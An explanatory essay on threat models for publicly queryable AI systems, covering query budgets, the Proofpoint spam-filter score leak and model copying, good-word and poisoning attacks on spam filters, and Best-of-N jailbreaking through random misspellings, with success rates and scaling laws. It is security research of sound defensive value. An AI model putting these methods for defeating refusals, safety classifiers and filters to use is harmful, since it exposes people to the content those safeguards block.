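# Threat models for generative AI that the public can query through chat and APIs

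## What an attacker can do with a model open to queries

Generative AI systems produce new text, images or other material on request. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text and build a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Their developers keep the models on their own servers. The public can type into a chat window on a website or in an app, or write software that sends requests through an application programming interface (API) and collects the replies. Either way, users decide what to send and usually get a reply within seconds.

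Someone who wants a model to write instructions that its developer forbids, or to recite private text from its training data, can send a request, read the reply, change the wording and try again, all without breaking into anything. Many older machine-learning systems didn't let outsiders do this. For example, a company would run a model overnight over stored customer records, and the customers never saw the scores. How much this difference matters depends on the attacker's goals and abilities. Security researchers write down their assumptions about both in a threat model.

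### The four parts of a threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about an adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper is mainly about image classifiers and inputs altered to fool them, but its reason for stating these assumptions applies equally to chatbots. Nobody can test a claim that a system is secure until the defender specifies what kind of attacker it should withstand, but after that a single experiment can refute the claim.

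The threat model for a system that anyone can query needs a fourth part, the attacker's budget. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the natural unit for this budget is the number of calls to the target model. Calls are scarce because commercial APIs impose quotas and rate limits, and repeated hostile requests can bring warnings or a suspended account. The paper defines the attack success rate at budget B as the fraction of forbidden requests for which the attack obtains the forbidden answer at least once in at most B calls. Every separately generated reply counts as a call, even if several come back together in one batched request.

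The call budget B can change which attack looks stronger, so a success rate is hard to interpret without it. Against a small Llama model, an attack that used a second model to rewrite and prune its prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls, while one that kept sampling random variants succeeded on 43.5%. By 100 calls, random sampling was ahead, 96.0% to 91.5%.

Some researchers deliberately leave limits on the attacker's resources out of their threat models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) assumes an adversary with plenty of computing power, because it examines whether a defence works at all, not how much computing power it takes to break. The paper argues that a defence offers no real security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. That seems right for computing power, which an attacker can buy elsewhere. Queries to the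 target model are different, because the defender grants them and can cut them off.

The standard list of attacker goals comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An attacker may try to make a system unavailable, make it perform wrongly, or get private information out of it. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system will produce.

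Two of these goals suit an outsider who can only query the model. The first is to get an unsafe answer, such as working malware or help with a weapon. An input that gets such an answer past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. The second is extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce training text it has memorised, word for word or nearly so. Extraction can expose personal details or copyrighted work.

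Success is harder for an attacker to recognise when extracting training data than when seeking an unsafe answer. An unsafe answer is visible on the screen, although it may take an expert to tell whether it is correct. A fluent paragraph containing a name and telephone number may be a real record from the training data or an invention. To find out, the attacker needs a copy of the original or a statistical test of whether the text was in the training set. Vassilev and colleagues describe work on GPT-2, an early language model, that relied on such a test. They also note that the more of a text an attacker already knows, the more of it the attacker can extract.

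Few studies have tried to get both unsafe answers and training data out of the same products. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested 17 chat products for both as they stood in November 2024. Multi-turn attacks produced unsafe answers in 39.5% to 54.6% of attempts, depending on the category, and single messages did so in 20.7% to 28.3%. When the goal was training data, single messages succeeded 0.4% of the time and multi-turn attacks never did. The products are old and the techniques were already published, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but they do suggest that a technique that gets past refusals won't necessarily extract memorised text.

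### Query access

NIST's glossary defines query access as a capability to "issue queries to a trained machine learning model and obtain predictions or generations". An attacker with query access alone cannot alter the training data, change the model's parameters, or plant text in documents that the model will later read. NIST's taxonomy lists each of those as a separate capability.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, query access also varies in how much control the user has over generation and how rich the returned information is. The user may be able to adjust settings such as temperature, which sets how random the choice of each token is, or a logit bias, which makes specified tokens more or less likely. The interface may return only the text, several alternative replies, or the log probability of each token (the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it).

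Richer answers can reveal more information per query. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses the bound that a single query yields at most log₂(l) bits if the answer has only l possible values. A filter that answers "spam" or "not spam" therefore reveals at most one bit per query. A reply of 200 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, could in principle carry more than 3,000 bits.

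Most of those bits are of no use to the attacker. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, try to measure the ones that are. They write Z for everything the attacker observes in one reply and T for the thing the attacker wants to find out, for instance whether a given input will trigger a harmful answer. The mutual information I(Z;T) is then the number of useful bits per query. To bring the chance of failure down to ε, they argue, an attacker needs on the order of

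log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

queries. With a tolerated failure rate of 1% the numerator is about 6.6. If each reply leaks a hundredth of a useful bit, the attacker needs roughly 660 queries, and if it leaks a tenth of a bit, roughly 66. The formula works better as a scaling rule than as the exact minimum the paper presents. A reply that settled a yes-or-no question outright would carry one bit, and one query would then be enough however small ε was.

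The scaling held up well in their experiments, which covered seven models from 2024 and 2025 and three kinds of attack: jailbreaks, recovery of a developer's hidden instructions, and recovery of text that a model had supposedly unlearned. Attackers who saw only the text of the answers needed about a thousand queries. Seeing token-level scores cut that to about a hundred, and seeing the model's written-out reasoning cut it to a few dozen. These numbers will differ for newer models. A provider can therefore make attacks require more queries by returning less information. Vassilev and colleagues list such restrictions among the available defences, but warn that they also make the model less useful to honest users.

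### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing beyond what they can learn by using it. Grey-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box attacks by whether the attacker receives the model's output scores or only the finished text.

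A member of the public with a chat account is a black-box attacker. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, assumes that such an attacker reads every response, including refusals, adapts the next prompt accordingly, and may develop attacks on a substitute model. The substitute can be a model whose parameters anyone may download, which gives the attacker white-box access to it. Attacks developed on the substitute sometimes also work on the closed system.

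Carlini and colleagues add that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep something small secret, as cryptographers do with keys, provided it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it through queries. A chatbot's parameters are a reasonable secret as long as they do not leak, but a fixed list of forbidden words is not, because a patient user can discover it by trying words.

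That example also shows that an attacker who can make enough queries can learn how a model behaves. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) places black-box and white-box attacks at opposite ends of a single scale, based on the number of queries allowed. An attacker with unlimited queries would eventually know the model's behaviour on every input, which for many purposes is as good as having the model.

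### Batch prediction and on-demand generation

The textbook chapter *Offline and Online Operation* gives a typical example of batch prediction. A company collects the day's new sales prospects, scores them all at once with a model, and stores the scores in a database. The scores are in the sales and marketing teams' dashboards by the start of the next business day, so it doesn't matter whether the run took 50 milliseconds or half an hour.

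A prospect who wanted to raise their own score could change what they enter on the company's web form, but they would have to guess which details count. They would then wait for the overnight run, and the only sign of the result might be whether a salesperson called. A chatbot user has more control over the input, sees the model's response directly and within seconds, and can more easily find out which changes work.

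| | Nightly batch prediction | On-demand generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the input | The operator, from stored records | The user, who can send almost anything |
| Who sees the output | The operator's staff | The user who asked |
| How soon | After the next scheduled run | Within seconds |
| How often one may retry | Once per run, if the outsider can change the record at all | At once, until a quota or a ban intervenes |
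| What comes back | A score or a label | Free text, sometimes with scores |

A slow schedule and results hidden from outsiders protect a nightly scoring job, but even older kinds of predictive model can lack one or both protections. A bank's card-fraud model may have to answer in less than 50 milliseconds, while the customer stands at the till and learns whether the payment went through. A shop may compute its recommendations in a batch and then email them to the customers they concern. If either protection changes, so does the threat model, and an operator can change one by accident, as when a spam filter leaks its scores.

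An attacker who can query a classifier many times can sometimes fool it using only the labels it returns. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques for doing this typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, even when the attacker knows nothing about the model's design. At ten seconds per query, 1,000 queries take under three hours. An attacker who could alter only one record each night and see the result the next morning would need more than two and a half years.

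### Chat windows, APIs and discounted batches

For an attacker, the most obvious advantage of an API over a chat window is automation. A short program can send thousands of requests through an API and sort the replies. Unit 42 had access only to the web interfaces of the 17 products it tested, and because testing them at scale was hard, its staff worked by hand. They wrote five prompts for each strategy and goal and replayed each prompt five times. A script that controls a web browser can automate some of this work, but it is slower than an API, and a provider may notice it.

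An API may also offer the settings and extra outputs described above, which a chat window usually hides. Chat products tend to be free or to cost a flat monthly fee, with a cap on messages, whereas API customers pay for the tokens they send and receive. The chat window may therefore be cheaper for an attacker who needs only a few dozen queries. An attacker who needs tens of thousands has to use an API and budget for the tokens.

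Providers sell a cheaper batch service for customers who can wait, which is easily confused with batch prediction. OpenAI's *Batch API* promises results within 24 hours at half the normal price, with separate, higher rate limits. According to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, a customer can submit up to 100,000 requests at once, most batches finish within an hour, and the results stay available for 29 days. According to OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ*, the replies come in output files instead of appearing word by word. For an attacker, this is ordinary query access with a delay and a lower price, because the customer still writes every request and gets every answer back.

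### Queries and adaptive rounds

Whether the delay matters depends on how the attack works. Kaneko and Baldwin distinguish adaptive attacks, in which each new query depends on the replies so far, from non-adaptive attacks, which use queries prepared in advance. In their tests, when the useful information per query doubled, adaptive attacks needed about half as many queries. Non-adaptive attacks needed far more queries and showed no such relation.

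An attacker can also take an approach in between, sending queries in batches and reading the answers only after each batch is sent. Computer scientists measure this by counting rounds. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018) defines a procedure as r-adaptive if it takes r rounds and no query depends on the answers to other queries in the same round. A round may hold one query or ten thousand. The number of queries mostly determines how much the attacker pays and how much they risk a ban, while the number of rounds determines how long they have to wait.

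To some extent an attacker can trade one for the other. *Learning Partitions with Optimal Query and Round Complexities* (2025) works out the exchange rate for a tidy problem: sort n items into k hidden groups by asking, for two items at a time, whether they belong together. Leaving constant factors aside, a method with r rounds needs

n^(1 + 1/(2^r − 1)) × k^(1 − 1/(2^r − 1))

queries. Take 1,000 items in 10 groups. If all the questions must go out at once, the formula gives a million. Two rounds bring it down to about 46,000 and three to about 19,000, while a method that may wait for each answer before asking the next question needs about 10,000. So most of the saving comes from the first few rounds.

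Jailbreaking may not behave like sorting. For the minimisation problems in the 2018 paper, unlike with sorting, extra parallel queries do not make up for missing rounds. A slow system does hold back this kind of search, in which each step starts where the last one ended.

Suppose an attack needs 20 rounds of 50 queries, with each round based on the results of the one before. The attack takes 200 seconds against a chatbot that answers in 10 seconds and accepts all 50 queries of a round in parallel. It takes 20 days against a nightly job whose results the attacker can see each morning. If the attacker can't see those results, the attack can't get past the first round. Through a discounted batch API, the attack takes about 20 hours if every batch comes back in an hour, and 20 days if every batch takes the full 24 hours.

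A batch service is more practical for an attack with only one round. An attacker who sends thousands of random variants of the same request, then searches the replies for a success, waits at most an extra day and pays half the usual price.

### Refusal training and safety classifiers

So far we have treated the model as a box that returns answers. A commercial chatbot usually has at least two safeguards that limit which of the model's capabilities a user can reach.

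A language model gets most of its abilities, both useful and dangerous, from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. Developers then train it further. Vassilev and colleagues use OpenAI's InstructGPT as their example. People first write example answers for the model to imitate. People also compare alternative replies, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model towards replies that the second model scores highly. If the examples and comparisons favour declining a request for a weapon design, the model learns to decline, which is called refusal training.

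Refusal training changes what a model tends to do but leaves most of its capabilities in place, which is why jailbreaks are possible. Vassilev and colleagues describe two general weaknesses. First, refusal training covers a narrower range of inputs than pre-training, so a model may be able to interpret a request in an unusual form that is unlike anything it has learned to refuse. Second, refusal training can conflict with the model's training to follow users' instructions, and an attacker can word a request so that the model complies instead of refusing.

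A safety classifier is a separate model that reads the user's request, the reply, or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. A jailbreak then has to get the main model to answer and also look harmless to the classifier. How much protection this adds depends on whether the two models miss the same attacks. If each misses one attack in ten independently of the other, only one in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same ones, one in ten still does. Vassilev and colleagues warn of such correlated failures and point out that attackers can target the classifiers as well.

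The two safeguards also differ in what an attacker learns from a failed attempt. A refusal written by the model may explain what was wrong with the request or answer part of it, and either helps the attacker revise the request. A classifier that only blocks the exchange reveals at most one bit, which is whether it blocked. Without a limit on attempts, though, an attacker who tries every ten seconds could collect up to 360 bits in an hour.

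## A spam filter that revealed its scores

Spam filters were among the first machine-learning systems in computer security and so, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), among the first that people attacked. Suppose a company's filter scores each day's mail in a nightly batch, drops whatever it classifies as spam and never notifies the senders. A spammer can send it anything but gets no feedback.

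*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed practitioners, and 48.1% of them reported that their model could not be queried. Operators who did allow queries tended to allow either very few or an unlimited number, whereas academic work usually assumes a number in between.

### Attacks without feedback

Guessing is the simplest way for an outsider to attack a closed system. Network intrusion detectors, which look for break-ins in a network's traffic, are not designed for outsiders to query. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the most practical attacks on them are blind changes to the traffic, which require no knowledge of the model.

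An attacker with more resources can train a substitute model on similar data, find inputs that fool it, and send them to the real system. Researchers call this a transfer attack. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested it on Magika, a model that Gmail used to identify an attachment's file type before passing the file to a specialised malware scanner. With Magika's exact parameters, they could make it misidentify about 90% of files by changing 10 bytes in each. With one substitute, which had the same design but different random starting values, the rate was 35%. When they trained several substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the rate was nearly as high as with the exact parameters.

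Finding these changes required Magika's published design and 20 million similar files, but no queries to the target. Google has since deployed a better-defended version, against which a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

Outsiders can also tamper with the training data, an attack called poisoning. Many spam filters retrain on the mail they receive, so spammers write some of the training data. Nelson and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. Their "dictionary attack" uses spam messages that contain a whole dictionary of words. After training on these messages, the filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam and begins to block legitimate mail. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter unusable. A second attack, which relied on detailed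 knowledge of one particular email, kept that email out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) puts the probability of poisoning close to zero in practice, partly because operators can check who labels their data and can go back to an older copy. Mail filters are more exposed than most systems because anyone can send them text, but size still protects the large ones. Poisoning 1% of a 500,000-message training set would mean getting 5,000 messages into it. The dictionary attack also makes a filter block good mail, while most spammers want their bad mail delivered.

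### The same attack with and without queries

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how much feedback helps a spammer who disguises a message by adding innocent words. They tried the attack with and without test queries on two kinds of filter. They trained both on 500,000 messages that volunteer users of Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, had labelled as spam or legitimate.

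Both filters give each word a weight, which is positive if the word suggests spam and negative if it suggests legitimate mail. They add up the weights in a message and block it if the total exceeds a threshold. A naive Bayes filter sets each weight separately, based on how often the word occurs in each kind of mail. A maximum entropy (maxent) filter sets all the weights together to separate the two kinds as well as possible. Lowd and Meek chose thresholds at which each filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. They then worked out how many added words would bring the median blocked spam message down to the threshold, which is enough to get half of the blocked spam through.

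A spammer without feedback has to guess which words have negative weights. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers already used them. Common English words helped, but the attack needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. The best guesses were words frequent in ordinary text and rare in a public archive of spam. With the right source of ordinary text, 112 such words were enough against a naive Bayes filter and 149 against a maxent one.

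Those two figures overstate how well a blind attacker would do. The 112 words came from a list based on Reuters news articles, and an attacker using that list needed 735 words against maxent. The 149 came from a list based on posts to Usenet, an early online discussion system, and an attacker using that list needed 257 words against naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek could pick the better list for each filter because they could see the weights, but a spammer who couldn't see them would have had to guess.

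An attacker who can send test queries first finds a borderline message by turning a legitimate email into spam one word at a time until the filter blocks it. They then add dictionary words to this barely blocked message, one word per test. If the message now gets through, the added word has a negative weight. A longer version of the attack also finds the most effective words by checking which of them can outweigh various words that suggest spam.

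| Attack | Words needed against naive Bayes (queries) | Words needed against maxent (queries) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best list without feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

When not under attack, the maxent filter was more accurate than naive Bayes and let through 31% less spam. But attackers also gained more from testing it, because it relied heavily on a few words with very large weights.

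The longer attack is worthwhile only if the target is large enough. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

Slow answers would barely have hindered the simpler attack. The attacker can fix the order of the steps towards the borderline message in advance and send them all at once. The tests of different words do not depend on one another, so they can also go out together. An attacker willing to send some extra messages could therefore finish in two adaptive rounds. Against a nightly filter, that would take two nights, provided the spammer could see which messages it blocked. Hiding its output protects the sealed filter far more than being slow does.

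The only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. When up to 100 good words were added to each message, the maxent filter blocked over 99% less spam. After they retrained both filters on disguised messages, each blocked about as much spam as it had before the attack. This shows that a word list stops working well once the filter has been trained on messages that use it. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that an operator can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists, but the result doesn't establish this. They expected little benefit from adding random errors to the filter's answers, since an attacker can repeat a test and average the results.

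The good-word attack has also worked outside email. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* describes how researchers rediscovered it against Cylance, an antivirus product. They reverse-engineered the product, found the text strings it associated with trusted programs, and added them to malicious files. Cylance then classified those files as harmless.

### Proofpoint's email headers

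A companion paper, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005), described the general problem of learning just enough about a classifier to attack it. Two security researchers, Pearce and Landers, did this to a commercial spam filter made by Proofpoint, which sells email protection to businesses. They published code for copying the filter as *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019). The code comes from their DerbyCon talk *42*, given on 7 September 2019.

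Proofpoint's filter wrote its scores into each email's header, a block of technical information that mail programs normally hide. The header goes to the recipient, so an outside sender should never have seen the scores. However, some customers' mail servers returned messages addressed to people who did not exist. The filter had already scored these messages, so anyone who wrote to an invented address at one of these companies got the message back with its scores.

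According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the researchers sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores. They focused on one score, mlxlogscore, because it correlated with several of the others. It generally lay between 1 and 999, with higher values for safer messages. They trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, then studied this copy to find words associated with good scores, such as "calculation" and "asset", and bad scores, such as "software" and "unsub". They used these findings to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter.

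ATLAS describes the last step as bypassing Proofpoint's system. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the flaw's entry in a US government database of software vulnerabilities, states only that an attacker could craft emails that receive preferable scores, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". A better score makes delivery more likely but does not guarantee it.

Each score could give the researchers about ten bits of information, while a verdict alone would have given at most one. Lowd and Meek's attacker had to find a borderline message first, because adding a good word to an obvious spam message lowers its total without changing the verdict. An attacker who can see the total can skip this step. If a filter adds up weights and returns the sum, the attacker can find a word's exact weight by comparing the scores of two messages that differ only by that word.

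Once Pearce and Landers had their copy, they could test as many messages on it as they liked, at almost no cost and without Proofpoint noticing. Collecting the scores by email may have been slow, but they only had to do it once, and the copy could then score new messages immediately. They needed the real filter again only to check the finished emails.

### Proofpoint's reply

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that the flaw affected every version of its Email Protection product, but argued that an attacker could do little with it. The researchers had modelled an interim score within a spam engine called MLX, and the product did not use that score directly to block spam. MLX played no part in detecting viruses or other malware. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. The vast majority of its customers also ran a second engine, the Stateful Composite Scoring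 Service, which updated its scoring model in real time and separately for each recipient.

Customers could stop the leak by configuring Recipient Verification, which keeps mail for non-existent addresses from reaching the server that would bounce it. They could also remove the score header without making the filter less effective.

The second engine provides the best of these arguments. Bounced mail was addressed to people who do not exist, so its scores are a poor guide to a model that differs for every real recipient. Customers who relied on MLX alone did not have this protection.

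The score's interim status matters less, because an attacker only needs a score that tends to rise and fall with the final decision. The effect of the five-minute updates depends on what they changed. A new rule against the latest spam campaign could easily leave unchanged how the filter weighs a word like "calculation". The retraining that worked for Lowd and Meek used examples of the attack, but an attacker who experiments on an offline copy gives the defender few examples.

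Recipient Verification stops attackers from getting scores through bounced mail, but only for customers who configure it, and an attacker can look for those who haven't. Mail that reaches a real mailbox still carries the scores, and anyone with an account at the company may be able to read them there.

The published severity score is 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard method for rating software flaws. Proofpoint's breakdown of the score describes a difficult attack that needs no account, exposes a limited amount of information and doesn't affect the system's integrity or availability. The rating therefore covers only the leak of the filter's scores, not any malicious email that those scores might help to deliver. It seems fair as a rating of the leak, but it doesn't measure how useful the copy would be to an attacker.

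The score also gives Proofpoint's position little independent support, because the company published the same number in its own reply as a revised score. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the 3.7 along with a 4.3 (medium) from an older version of CVSS.

Proofpoint's *AI Model Card* (2026) describes several layers of detection and regular retraining on feedback from live use. The company does not disclose its training methods, to protect them. This secrecy would not have stopped Pearce and Landers, who needed only emails and the scores the filter assigned to those emails.

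### The system around the model

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* largely agrees with Proofpoint. It judges the case low risk because the researchers did not attack several other parts of the detection system. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) criticises the research field more broadly for commonly testing defences by giving the attacker direct and unlimited access to the model. To pass such a test, a defence has to be almost perfect and built into the model, because the test ignores everything else an operator can do, such as logging queries, limiting their rate or blocking an account.

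Eykholt and colleagues give the example of a batch system, a model that checks a hospital's access logs. A 2023 paper by Xu and colleagues describes how a doctor or nurse could hide improper access to patient records from this model. The model examines about 82,000 accesses at a time, meant to represent one week. Even in the version where the attacker knows only 30% of the log, they know about 24,700 accesses. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a physician working seven days a week would observe about 140. They add that medical staff would not normally have access to the detection model. Someone in the IT department might, but they could bypass the model entirely.

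They also object to counting all queries equally. When a security model flags a query, the operator may investigate or block the sender, so a failed attempt can set the attacker back far more than a successful one. In systems with no public interface, the attacker may have to infer the result from indirect signs. For example, if malware stops contacting its owner, a detector has probably caught it.

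Eykholt and colleagues ran a black-box attack on an image classifier to show how conspicuous an attacker's test queries can be. The attack succeeded in all 100 trials, after about 72 queries on average. They then added a simple detector that compared new queries with the previous 50, and it caught the attacker in 87 of 100 trials. An attacker can get past this detector by sending enough harmless queries between the hostile ones, but the attack takes longer and costs more.

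The Proofpoint case only partly supports the argument made by Eykholt and colleagues. The second engine did limit what an attacker could gain from copying the first. But the scores leaked through the surrounding system, from a header that showed customers how the filter had scored their mail and a server that returned undeliverable messages. Unlimited queries were also a realistic assumption here. As Eykholt and colleagues note, the filter was part of an email scanning service and would answer any number of queries, and the copy had no limit either.

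Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use harmless queries to train a copy of the model and then attack the copy offline, and they offer no solution. They also accept that the usual black-box threat model is reasonable for services that must answer public queries. For those services, their results suggest that monitoring can only slow an attacker who keeps probing the model.

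## Repeating a request thousands of times

Lowd and Meek's spammer sent thousands of test messages to learn which words a filter trusted. An attacker can also send thousands of messages to a chatbot without using the refusals to decide what to send next. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, a program makes random changes to the spelling of one forbidden request and sends each version until a reply contains the forbidden answer.

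Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their program shuffled letters within words, capitalised letters at random and swapped some characters for others, while keeping the request readable. It needed only the text of the replies. The models they attacked are now two years old, so the reported success rates are out of date, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of success against any model whose safeguards sometimes fail.

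### Why a refusal is a matter of chance

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. When someone makes a forbidden request, refusal training makes the tokens that begin a refusal very likely, but it rarely reduces the probability of all other tokens to zero. Occasionally the software picks a token that starts an answer instead, and the model may continue that answer. So each request has some probability p of producing a forbidden answer in a single try, and one refusal shows only that p is below 100%.

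At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the same request should get nearly the same reply each time. Hughes and colleagues sent each request unchanged 500 times at that setting, which barely raised the success rate on most models. However, their attack randomly misspells the request, so each version is a new input with new probabilities. With 10,000 versions per request, running at temperature 0 cost the attack only 0.7% of its success rate on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest loss among the text models. A provider could not stop the attack just by setting the temperature to 0.

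The successful versions were not reliable jailbreaks. When the researchers sent them again 100 times at temperature 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful reply 46% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 15% of the time. They also found no pattern linking particular misspellings to particular requests.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose every try succeeds with the same probability p, and no try affects another. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

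1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try independently has a probability p = 0.1% of succeeding, the chance that 1,000 tries all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has a 63% chance of at least one success. That chance is 9.5% with 100 tries and 95% with 3,000.

The formula doesn't hold if the tries are copies of one another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Depth, Not Breadth*. One of their attacks produced the same prompt every time, and they were running the model at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so 100 tries amounted to one. They raised the temperature, reran everything, and recommend counting how many of the replies differ. A safety classifier can cause a similar problem for the attacker, since it will usually classify the same text the same way. The provider may also close the account before the attacker has made all the tries.

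The formula also applies to grading mistakes. An attacker who sends 10,000 versions needs a program to spot the successful reply. If that program wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 on average, it has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4o as the grader and checked everything it flagged by hand. False alarms had already stopped some runs early, so a few of their success rates may be too low.

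A bigger complication is that p, the chance that a single try succeeds, differs greatly between requests. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent 100 forbidden requests to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, without disguising them. Within 5 tries each, 5 requests succeeded. If all 100 had the same p, about 56 should have succeeded within 80 tries, but only 9 did. On GPT-4o, the number rose from 7 within 5 tries to 11 within 80. A few requests had a fair chance of success on each try, and most had almost none.

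### Results at 10,000 tries

Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of forbidden requests, and sent up to 10,000 versions of each at temperature 1. When they sent each request once in plain words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. The costs in the table are their estimates for a full run, including the grader.

| Model | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries | Cost of 10,000 |
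| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | $321 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $3,428 |

The attack also succeeded on 94% of requests to a small Llama model and 52% of requests to a version with circuit breakers, a defence that tries to interrupt the model's internal processing when the model starts to produce something harmful. Similar attacks worked with images, by varying the fonts and backgrounds, and with speech, by varying the speed and pitch. The version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 adds OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to the systems the method could break.

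Two of the researchers' choices raised the success rates. They counted any reply with information relevant to the request as a success, even if it was incomplete, though they say most successes were comprehensive. They also switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same.

With 500 tries at temperature 1, misspelling the request raised the success rates on Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to between 3.5 and 22 times what the unchanged request achieved. This is one reason Luo and Han's low figures for Claude Sonnet 4 don't show that it would resist Best-of-N. Zhang and colleagues later ran the misspelling attack on three small open models with no added defence, and with 100 tries it succeeded on 89%, 92% and 62% of requests.

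### Where the power law comes from

The success rates in the table rise in a regular way. Hughes and colleagues found that for most models they fit a power law,

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

where N is the number of tries, and a and b are constants for each model. The left-hand side is near zero when almost every request succeeds, and larger when few do. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using natural logarithms, it is 0.89 at 100 tries, 0.47 at 1,000 and 0.25 at 10,000, so each tenfold increase in tries multiplies it by about 0.53. Someone who knew only the first two figures could have predicted a success rate of 78% at 10,000 tries, which is what the experiment found.

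For any single request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, which is much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this exponential decline for individual requests in the data from Hughes and colleagues. The slower power-law decline appears only in the average across requests.

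A test set might contain equal numbers of four kinds of request, whose chances of success on a single try are 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

| Tries | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

Each kind of request goes from usually failing to almost always succeeding within a hundredfold increase in tries. The average success rate rises by only about 25 percentage points per tenfold increase, because the easy requests have already succeeded and the hardest have barely started to. Real requests seem to have a similar spread. Hughes and colleagues found that the number of tries before the first success was spread roughly evenly across orders of magnitude, and that requests hard on one model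 tended to be hard on others.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of requests with single-try success probability p is proportional to p^(b − 1) as p approaches zero. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, b is about 0.28, so the density is proportional to p^(−0.72), and requests become more crowded as p gets closer to zero. Their theory also explains why success on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every request succeeded within the budget, so there was no group of very hard ones to slow the average down.

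### What extrapolation can and cannot show

Hughes and colleagues fitted the power law to the first 1,000 tries and used it to predict the success rate at 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points. A developer can therefore test a model with a tenth of the queries and still get a fair idea of how often an attacker who can make 10,000 tries would succeed on the same set of requests.

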